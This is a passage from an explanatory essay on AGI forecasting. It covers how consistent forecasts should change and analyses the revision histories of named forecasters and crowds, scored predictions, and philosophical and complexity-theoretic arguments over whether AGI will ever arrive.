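In the example above, uncertainty starts at 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.242. After a year it is zero if AGI has arrived and 0.250 if not, for an average of 0.200, so the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.042. The expected movement is 0.2 × 0.41² + 0.8 × 0.10², which is also 0.042.

A forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time the question is settled, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Going from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again adds up to 0.27 before the question is settled. One such path proves little, because a consistent forecaster can follow it by chance. If a large group of forecasts on unrelated questions moves this much on average, the forecasters are overreacting to news or noise.

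The test also helps explain the AI Futures Project's answer to a reader who asked whether a year of new data should make its forecast less uncertain. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily grow. If AGI came to look further away, the forecast would spread over more years.

The test is hard to apply to AGI because few forecasters regularly publish a probability for the same event and date. Most publish a median date instead, and they often change the event they are forecasting.

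### Two forecasters since 2018

The best records of how individuals' forecasts have changed are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
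|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Lifland later guessed the medians from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given of AGI by 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. The figure for November 2020 is the date by which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. His forecast therefore appears to move by 20 years within 2020 partly because the question changed.

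Lifland's forecasts roughly show how his probability for a fixed date changed. In 2021 he broadly agreed that transformative AI had a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised this to about 20%, and his median of January 2035 implies slightly more than 50%. A consistent forecaster's probability can rise from 10% to 50% at most one time in five. A probability of 50% means the event follows half of these rises, so if they were more frequent, the event would happen more than 10% of the time. A rise like Lifland's is therefore unusual but doesn't prove he made an error, especially since the milestone changed between forecasts.

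In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later years. Kokotajlo said in February that an argument by Lifland and a colleague had convinced him, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, had shaped his intuitions. In July, Lifland adjusted his forecast to account for corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. According to 80,000 Hours, the group's first model had also left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements to AI, and including it added one or two years to the forecast. Some of the delay therefore came from correcting the model rather than from AI falling short of expectations.

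Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, and several newspapers compared its date with a later median forecast. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so his median moved by about two and a half years in nine months.

Fast progress can still be disappointing, as it was for Ryan Greenblatt in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. That did not happen. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but he saw no very large jump.

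A forecaster might give a 25% chance to very fast progress, 50% to moderately fast progress and 25% to progress at the historical pace. If the probability of AGI by some date is 60%, 30% and 10% in these three cases, the overall probability is 32.5%. If progress then proves moderately fast, the forecast falls to 30%, even though progress was faster than the historical pace, because the earlier forecast already included some chance of very fast progress.

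In 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and AI Futures Project reported a similar shift for Lifland. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The group's forecasts for AI better than top experts at virtually everything also moved much earlier. In January, Kokotajlo's median for such a system was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035, but in November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of it before 2028. The November forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so the probabilities are somewhat higher than they would be without that condition.

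### Crowds, and Shane Legg

Forecasts on the site Metaculus shifted even more than Lifland's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the mean estimate of the wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five in four years. The passing of time accounts for four years of that 45-year drop. The charity warns of problems with Metaculus's definition of AGI, but found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates.

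The crowd's forecast then changed direction too. At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A year without AGI could by itself account for about 12 of those 28 months, as in the constant-hazard example.

A crowd's forecast can also change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. If newcomers to Metaculus were more excited about AI than the people already there, the average wait for AGI would have shrunk without any new evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* therefore follows only people who have given at least two dated forecasts.

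Shane Legg's forecasts are useful because they come from one person and have nearly the same deadline. He had given minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in November 2026 he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both forecasts refer to the end of 2027, his estimate rose even though less time was left, so his view changed by more than the 15-point difference suggests. If he had said 50% two years before the deadline, and then learned only that a year had passed without minimal AGI, a constant hazard would have lowered his figure to 29%. To reach 65% with about 13 months left, he must now think minimal AGI is considerably more likely to arrive in any given month than he thought before.

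### What a run of revisions means

From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland revised his median five times, making it earlier each time. If earlier and later revisions had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been one in 32. Such a run has several possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

He may have been slow to take in the evidence. A forecaster who revises too little after each surprise has to keep revising in the same direction, which makes the next revision predictable. The late reactions to METR's November report that Mowshowitz complained of would be an example, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. A forecaster who notices this habit should shorten their forecast immediately by as much as they expect to shorten it later.

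Lifland was slow to change his forecast partly because, in 2021, he discounted forecasts that AGI would arrive soon. He thought that people who work on AI tend to be biased towards expecting it soon, or enter the field because they already expect it. He later wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" AI progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

The evidence may also have been surprising each time, since even forecasters who reason perfectly will sometimes get five surprises in a row. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives specific reasons for his revision. AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster, so he moved strongly towards an earlier date for automating that research. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of the pace had ruled out the view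 that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back from the start, but one could still arise later. Because he separated the two questions, readers can see which evidence changed which belief.

A third explanation is that forecasters pick up the mood of the people around them. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Their views would be good evidence if they knew something he didn't, but poor evidence if they had influenced one another in the same way.

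80,000 Hours sees a boom-and-bust cycle in how people talk about AI. The excitement of early 2025 followed the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By the autumn people had noticed that these models were much better at mathematics and code but no better at booking a flight. People also noticed that more than two thirds of the models' improvement came from extra thinking time, which would be expensive to increase again. New models and coding tools brought the excitement back by February 2026. 80,000 Hours guessed that opinion had probably overshot both times and that progress had been steadier than opinion.

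The pattern of revisions helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations. The long fall from 2018 to 2024 looks more like slow learning or real surprise, because slow learning produces repeated revisions in one direction. The swings of 2025 and 2026 look more like overreaction, which produces reversals. The evidence is thin, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and share a model, so their two records should count as little more than one, and a reversal can also be the right response to news that changes direction.

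Tadepalli doubts the latest change in forecasts and calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". In his explainer of the METR report, he had shown that AI could account for most of Anthropic's acceleration if it made each researcher seven times faster. He later calculated that, with such a speedup, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which he found implausible. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. On the same assumptions, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, which is hard to explain if the other companies' better internal models determine which company leads.

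The two companies differ, and the OpenAI question compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Still, forecasters who moved their dates several years closer after the METR report should have moved them part of the way back after seeing OpenAI's survey. If hardly any did, that would be a sign that mood was influencing their forecasts.

### Forecasts that have come due

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

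Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected AI to score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year early. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

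Revenue surprised people too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

Todd's explanation of his errors makes the record less damning than it appears. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers about halfway between that trend and the older one, as an uncertain forecaster should. But all these forecasts would then be too low if the faster trend continued and too high if it did not. A dozen misses in one direction may therefore reflect a single surprise about the trend.

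The AI 2027 scenario came close for a different reason, since it described an unusually fast course of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method, since counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones, had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February.

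A larger group also did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
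| Software problems from real projects | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were roughly right about what AI could do, but they greatly underestimated what customers would pay and overestimated how much the public would worry.

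### Dates that passed without AGI

Over longer periods, forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, includes several predictions by leading scientists. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that exponential growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

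The catalogue lists both predictions as falsified, but they failed in different ways. Simon left no room for doubt, so he was proved wrong when his prediction hadn't come true by 1985. Good claimed only a probability above 50%, and one miss doesn't refute that, because a forecaster who says 55% should be wrong 45% of the time. The catalogue includes failed predictions and open ones but none that came true, so nobody can use it to work out how often such predictions fail.

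Moravec's case matters most for today's forecasts because he, too, extended a trend to a threshold. By the estimate in Davidson's 2021 report, computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable in about 2000. The hardware was available by Moravec's date, as he had predicted, but it was not enough to produce the abilities he expected.

In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. In more than a third, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

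A forecaster can keep predicting AGI in twenty years without being inconsistent. If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, the median wait is always twenty years. If forecasters had given AGI even odds within twenty years in 1965, 1985 and 2005, the chance that all three periods would pass without it would have been one in eight. If they had given it 90% each time, the chance would have been one in a thousand. AGI's absence since 1965 is therefore strong evidence against confident forecasts but only weak evidence against even odds.

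The record of past forecasts is also a poor guide to the direction of the next error. The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied were mostly too early, while those that Todd scored were mostly too late. In 2021, Lifland distrusted forecasts that AGI would arrive soon, which was a sensible lesson from the older history. That distrust helped lead him to a median of 2060, which he has since moved more than 25 years earlier.

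Neither the old predictions nor the recent ones include a case in which forecasters saw AI approach AGI and correctly judged how far it had left to go. The old predictions failed when AI was far from general ability. The recent ones concern benchmarks and revenue, and accuracy on those does not seem to show who is right about AGI. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

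Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what a high score means. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away, and he and Lifland disagree largely over how closely benchmarks track progress towards it.

The choice of questions adds another bias. A forecast can be scored within a year or two only if its question has a quick, clear answer, and such questions are often about tasks whose results a computer can check. AI companies can train models on these tasks by rewarding correct answers. This is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes about choosing a new research direction. The forecasts that proved too low therefore come largely from the kinds of work where AI was likely to improve fastest. METR added more open-ended tasks to its measurements only in November 2026, so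 forecasters have almost no record on the work that may decide when AGI arrives.

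## Whether AGI must come eventually

A person can distrust every dated forecast and still believe that AGI will come some day, meaning that its cumulative probability approaches one over time. The usual argument for this belief has three premises: a machine with human-level intelligence is physically possible, people can engineer what is possible, and they will keep trying until they succeed. The argument includes no date, so the failure of Simon's prediction for 1985 doesn't count against it.

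In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) claimed that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". He used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, a somewhat lower standard than AGI, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

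He gave two arguments for this. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

Chalmers was less confident about dates. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (before about 2040). He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

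Chalmers uses the clause "absent defeaters" in place of the third premise, that people will persist. He argues that they will succeed if nothing stops them, and says that facts about AI alone cannot rule out a war or a decision to stop. So even if the rest of his argument is right, the probability of AGI can rise only as high as the probability that it arrives before something stops the work for good.

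Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which he proposed in several works including *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is more general. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every physically possible technological capability, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. Read literally, it is stronger than Chalmers's claim, because the rest of science would continue under a ban on AGI, and the conjecture then implies that the ban must eventually fail.

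The proviso that research continues is also too weak, because research can continue forever without being certain to succeed, for example if the hazard halves every year. The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline. It is more plausible for AGI than for most unbuilt technologies, since human brains show that matter can be intelligent. But brains don't show that a machine could do the same work at a competitive price, which both HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI require.

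### Whether a machine could do it

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, a computer can only run algorithms, an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and nobody can construct an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. That system is a living body in a natural and social environment. It is never in equilibrium, its parts depend on one another, and its behaviour changes with context. They think mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so faster computers would not help. Their argument doesn't appeal to a soul or to anything else outside physics.

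Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of their case on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But one good round and one bad round leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, so nearly everyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a round on average.

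Machine learning adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a set of examples. A low error rate on those examples is good evidence that the model will make few errors later only if later situations come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so success in training does not guarantee success in the world.

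But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. People have no guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain, a physical system, responds adequately to new situations without preparation. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. Chalmers adds that AI need not be a conventional computer program. If intelligence depends on some unusual physical process in the brain, engineers might build an artificial system that uses it too.

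Landgrebe and Smith also reject emulation. Simulating a brain exactly would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as those of the brain's surroundings. Even then, they say, the simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. Measuring a brain is difficult, but Chalmers needs only an approximate simulation. The second point seems to fail as an objection to AGI, because any human worker is also one path of such a system and can't predict the environment, but can still do the job.

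In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers considered a similar objection based on the brain's complexity. He allowed most of a century to simulate cells and their connections well, another for any other structure that matters, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Allowing this much time makes the premise more plausible, but the premise then implies nothing about the next few decades.

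Landgrebe and Smith's earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), compares a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. The comparison better supports their opponents' view. A forecast is useful although it leaves out almost everything about the atmosphere, and a partial emulation of the mind could likewise be enough for most AGI milestones.

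The AI results of 2025 and 2026 bear on part of this dispute. Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores are weak evidence of general ability because test questions leak into training data and many tests are faulty. They cite an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. They grant that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on tests whose content is constantly renewed, because machines can't handle sequences absent from their training.

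They published this in October 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Leaked answers cannot explain the proof, because no one had proved the hypothesis before. It is strong evidence against their prediction, but it doesn't refute their main thesis, because mathematics has fixed rules and their argument is about open environments that keep changing. The Stockholm café that lost most of its money under an AI manager is closer to that kind of environment. A run of successes in such settings would count heavily against them, while continued failures would leave it unclear whether AGI is impossible or merely late.

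### Whether people could engineer it

The second premise can fail even if the first is true, because some problems have solutions that nobody could find in any realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is such a problem. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists.

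They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and every possible method of machine learning, including ones not yet invented. The data are pairs of a situation and a behaviour that a human might show in it. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as the description gets longer, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. Ingenia may sometimes fail, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than some power of 1/*n*.

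The proof links this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. In that problem, a solver can draw samples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label. The solver must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, knowing that one of the two is true.

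Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on the samples and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best program beat chance, the solver could conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible under standard assumptions, so no such learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that claims of inevitable AGI are false.

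Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The proof needs a method that can learn from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Ingenia only has to learn from the distribution of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. The theorem shows that every learning method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a distribution.

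Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks learned to classify this standard collection in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. A learning method can work well on one kind of data because its design suits that kind, even if no method works on every kind. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure is hard to learn.

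This objection seems decisive against the proof, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. The theorem also can't support a forecast for the next few decades without more information. Intractability describes how fast the work grows as situations become more complex, but not how much work is needed for situations as complex as those people face.

Another reply, from *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), is that evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with human language on Earth. If producing them is intractable, then either P ≠ NP, a widely held assumption of complexity theory, is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened here.

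Evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth only by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, in a response to Chalmers, that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would find that evolution had succeeded here even if it almost always failed elsewhere. Octopuses became fairly intelligent independently of us, which is some evidence against such luck. Chalmers took the problem seriously enough to make emulation his main argument and evolution a secondary one. Evolution's success also doesn't show that a company could afford to repeat the process, which by Cotra's estimate took far more computation than any company can buy.

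Recent AI results don't test the theorem, which concerns imitation of human behaviour. A system can do human work without imitating humans. The enormous first version of the Riemann proof, for example, is hardly what a mathematician would write. But the results are evidence against what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem, which is that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard and only seem human-like in tests that aren't rigorous. It is difficult to see how a system no better than chance at imitating human behaviour could pass for human in a Turing test as often as GPT-4.5 did.

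### Whether people will keep trying

Only a permanent stop to research lowers the probability that AGI is ever built. A war that delays AGI by two centuries doesn't change that probability, provided that research eventually resumes.

Human extinction is the clearest example of something that would permanently prevent AGI, but only if it happens first. Most of the extinction risk that people attribute to AI comes from systems at least as capable as AGI, so it doesn't reduce the chance that AGI arrives. A pandemic, a war or an accident with a less capable AI could reduce that chance. Chalmers mentions nuclear war, a nanotechnology accident, and disasters caused by AI systems themselves.

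Survivors of a catastrophe might also lose the industry needed to make computers. The loss would be permanent only if every later attempt to rebuild failed, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the fuels and ores that were easy to reach. That is possible, but a surviving population could have thousands of years to try.

A permanent ban on AGI would have to hold every year. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. It can last forever only if the yearly chance of a breakdown falls toward zero fast enough. Governments would also have to enforce the ban everywhere while computers became cheaper, though AI short of AGI might help them find violators.

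Chalmers thought it entirely possible that governments would try to prevent human-level AI by legal, financial or military means, but he doubted that they could prevent it indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This is a good reason to doubt that one country would stop alone, but it applies much less to an agreement under which each country could verify that the others were complying.

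People might also lose interest. If narrower systems do most of the profitable work, and the remaining tasks are rare, cheap for people to do, or ones that customers prefer a person to do, companies might never automate the rest, especially everything required for a milestone as broad as HLMI. But every company, government and hobbyist would have to lose interest permanently, even as the cost of trying fell. General ability might also arrive as a by-product of other work, much as engineers who trained models to predict text got models that could write programs.

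Chalmers thought the most likely kind of defeater was a lack of motivation, including deliberate prevention, but he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters.

### A race between AGI and a permanent stop

Suppose that in every year in which neither has happened yet, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving and a permanent stop has a 1% chance, and that both can't happen in the same year. There is a 94% chance that the race continues into the next year. The probability that AGI comes first is therefore

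0.05 + 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.94² × 0.05 + … = 0.05/(1 − 0.94) = 5/6,

or about 83%. In general, if AGI has a yearly chance *a* and a permanent stop has a yearly chance *s*, the ceiling is *a*/(*a* + *s*). The remaining one in six is close to the 20% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts left for no agreed AGI before 2100, though their figure also covers later arrival.

Any chance of a permanent stop before AGI, even in a single year, keeps the probability that AGI ever arrives below 100%. The effect on near-term forecasts is small. With a 5% chance of AGI each year, adding a 1% annual chance of a permanent stop moves the median arrival only from the 14th year to the 15th, but it lowers the probability that AGI ever arrives to 83%. If the risk of a stop disappeared after 50 years, that probability would rise only to 84%, because by then either AGI or a permanent stop would usually have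 occurred.

The ceiling on the probability of AGI is much lower if the chance of it arriving in a given year, when it hasn't already, is small or falling. All four curves in the next table would eventually reach 100% if nothing could stop the research.

| Yearly chance of AGI if nothing has stopped the work | Ceiling with a 0.1% yearly chance of a stop | Ceiling with a 1% yearly chance of a stop |
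|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 98% | 83% |
| 1% every year | 91% | 50% |
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on | 96% | 81% |
| 1/370, 1/371, 1/372 and so on | 60% | 18.5% |

The last row continues Davidson's best guess for calendar years from 2027. On its own, the guess implies that AGI is certain to come, but over so many centuries that even if the yearly risk of a permanent stop is small, the stop will often come before AGI does. Someone who expects AGI eventually but not soon therefore has less reason to be sure of it than someone who expects it within decades.

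The chance of AGI and the chance of a stop may also rise together. Chalmers thought that people might become less willing to create human-level AI as it drew closer. More capable AI could also cause larger accidents. If both chances doubled, AGI would come sooner if it came at all, but the probability that it ever came would stay the same.

Doubts about the first two premises lower the ceiling further. A forecaster might give a 95% chance that a machine could have human-level intelligence and, if so, a 95% chance that people could engineer it. With the 5% and 1% hazards, the ceiling would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 5/6, or about 75%. Someone who fully accepts both premises and thinks a permanent stop is very unlikely can reasonably put the ceiling well above 90%.

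Such a person still doesn't know when AGI will arrive. If the yearly chances are 0.05% for AGI and 0.01% for a permanent stop, instead of 5% and 1%, the chance that AGI ever arrives is still five in six, but the median arrival time moves from about 15 years away to about 1,500.

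## What certainty by a named date would require

Someone who is sure that AGI will come some day needs further premises to be nearly sure that it will come by a particular year, *D*:

- AGI requires no more than some known amount of computing power, research and new ideas.
- Companies and researchers will supply that amount before *D*.
- Nothing will hold the work up past *D*.

If all three premises are true, AGI arrives by *D*, so the probability that all three are true is a minimum for the probability of AGI by then. A forecaster who gives each premise 90%, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a minimum of 73%. At 95% each the minimum is 86%, and a minimum of 99% requires about 99.7% on each. The actual probability may be higher, because AGI could need far less than the known limit and could arrive even if the work stops for a while. The limit matters most for strict certainty, which requires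 a year with a hazard of 100%, because only the limit could justify naming such a year. The forecaster must also be confident in the reasoning behind all these numbers.

### Bridges and dams

Engineers can often give a date because they know the target. If a bridge has to span 600 metres and its builders complete 10 metres a month, it should take 60 months. If the slowest plausible pace is 8 metres a month, it will take no more than 75. The builders can check at any time how much is left. Test scores, time horizons and computing power are all rising in AI, but there is no agreed figure for how much of any of them AGI requires.

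Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a similar comparison in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with the researcher Abram Demski. Demski largely accepted the picture in *AI 2027* and began with a probability of about 50% that rapidly self-improving general intelligence would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen would have disagreed with 15% too, but would not have found it strange, whereas he thought a figure above 50% required specific evidence. He argued that predicting people will finish the first bridge within a few years requires knowing what a bridge takes and how much of that is still unsolved, and ideally having seen a proof of concept for the core elements. He thought general intelligence probably required several ideas about algorithms, and he saw no strong evidence that researchers had most of them. Someone who knows so little about what remains, he argued, should spread the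 probability over a long period.

Demski replied that the same reasoning would have implied that bridges were far in the future, although bridges become much more likely once engineers are trying to build them. AI companies had also shown that they could change methods when an old one reached its limit. A model that only imitates human text can do little better than the people who wrote it. In 2022 companies added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer. In 2024 they added training on problems with checkable answers, which raised it to any problem whose answer someone can test.

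He compared the dispute to two people watching water rise behind a dam whose top neither can see. The water has risen exponentially and is now several feet deep. One person fears a flood, and the other says the dam is very tall. Benson-Tilsen answered that the recent rise had a known cause, the opening of another dam upstream. He meant that language models had absorbed a vast stock of human writing, which companies can do only once. Demski thought this water might burst a second dam, because a model that had merely absorbed everything people know could still combine all published ideas about AI and turn them into working code.

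Demski also said that if nothing changed by July 2030 except the size of training runs, which he expected to grow 568-fold, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by then. Most of his forecast therefore depended on changes in method that nobody had yet made. Such changes had happened roughly every two years, so he could count on only one or two more before AI itself had to speed up the research. When he spelled this out, he lowered his 50% to "something like 30%".

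A spectator at an earlier live debate between the two had pointed out that critics keep naming weaknesses in AI and optimists keep proposing fixes, so we should expect more weaknesses that nobody has named yet. Demski answered that researchers who fail can try again. That is a good reason to expect success eventually, but it doesn't give a date. If each weakness takes two years to fix, and each fix has an even chance of exposing another, the work is 97% likely to be finished within ten years. If that chance is 80%, the likelihood of finishing within ten years falls to 67%, and it takes 42 years to reach 99%. The researchers are equally persistent in both cases, but the time they need depends on how many weaknesses there are, which is unknown.

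Events since the exchange have favoured Demski on mathematics. He had complained that when models were asked for new proofs, they produced plausible arguments containing a logical error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to spot. In November 2026, as VentureBeat reported, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Benson-Tilsen had predicted, more narrowly, that in the next few years language models would probably not invent, on their own, many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their human colleagues. The proof is some evidence against the view behind that prediction, but people chose the problem and suggested the first strategy. The proof also doesn't show how many more ideas AGI needs.

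### Supplying enough in time

Even with a known limit, setting a date requires a forecast of how fast the inputs will grow. The date for near-certainty is later than the median date, so the forecast has to hold for longer, including the years when growth is most likely to have slowed.

In the earlier example, a trend doubles every six months, and the threshold is about ten doublings away, with a standard deviation of three. The median is therefore five years away, and the 99% point is eight and a half years away, after 17 doublings. If the doubling time lengthens to two years after the fifth year, the median doesn't change, but the 99% point moves to 19 years. Two forecasters who agree about the next five years can thus differ by a decade over when AGI is nearly certain.

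Like Patel, Demski expected growth in investment to slow by about 2030 and the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply afterwards. Benson-Tilsen asked why the chance should drop so sharply, since AGI might just as well need slightly more work or a great deal more. Demski explained that the money would run out fairly suddenly, while his doubts about present methods would grow gradually. His answer explains a high probability before 2030, but anyone who shares his view and is not already nearly certain of AGI by 2030 will find it hard to be nearly certain of it by 2035 or 2040.

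### Delays of months and delays of decades

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecast dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't estimate the chance that something will hold up the work. The group admitted that it had been unclear, since its documentation had implied an adjustment for slowdowns while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It considers a conditional forecast more informative than a guess about how likely various slowdowns are. That is reasonable, but a reader who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive still has to make that guess.

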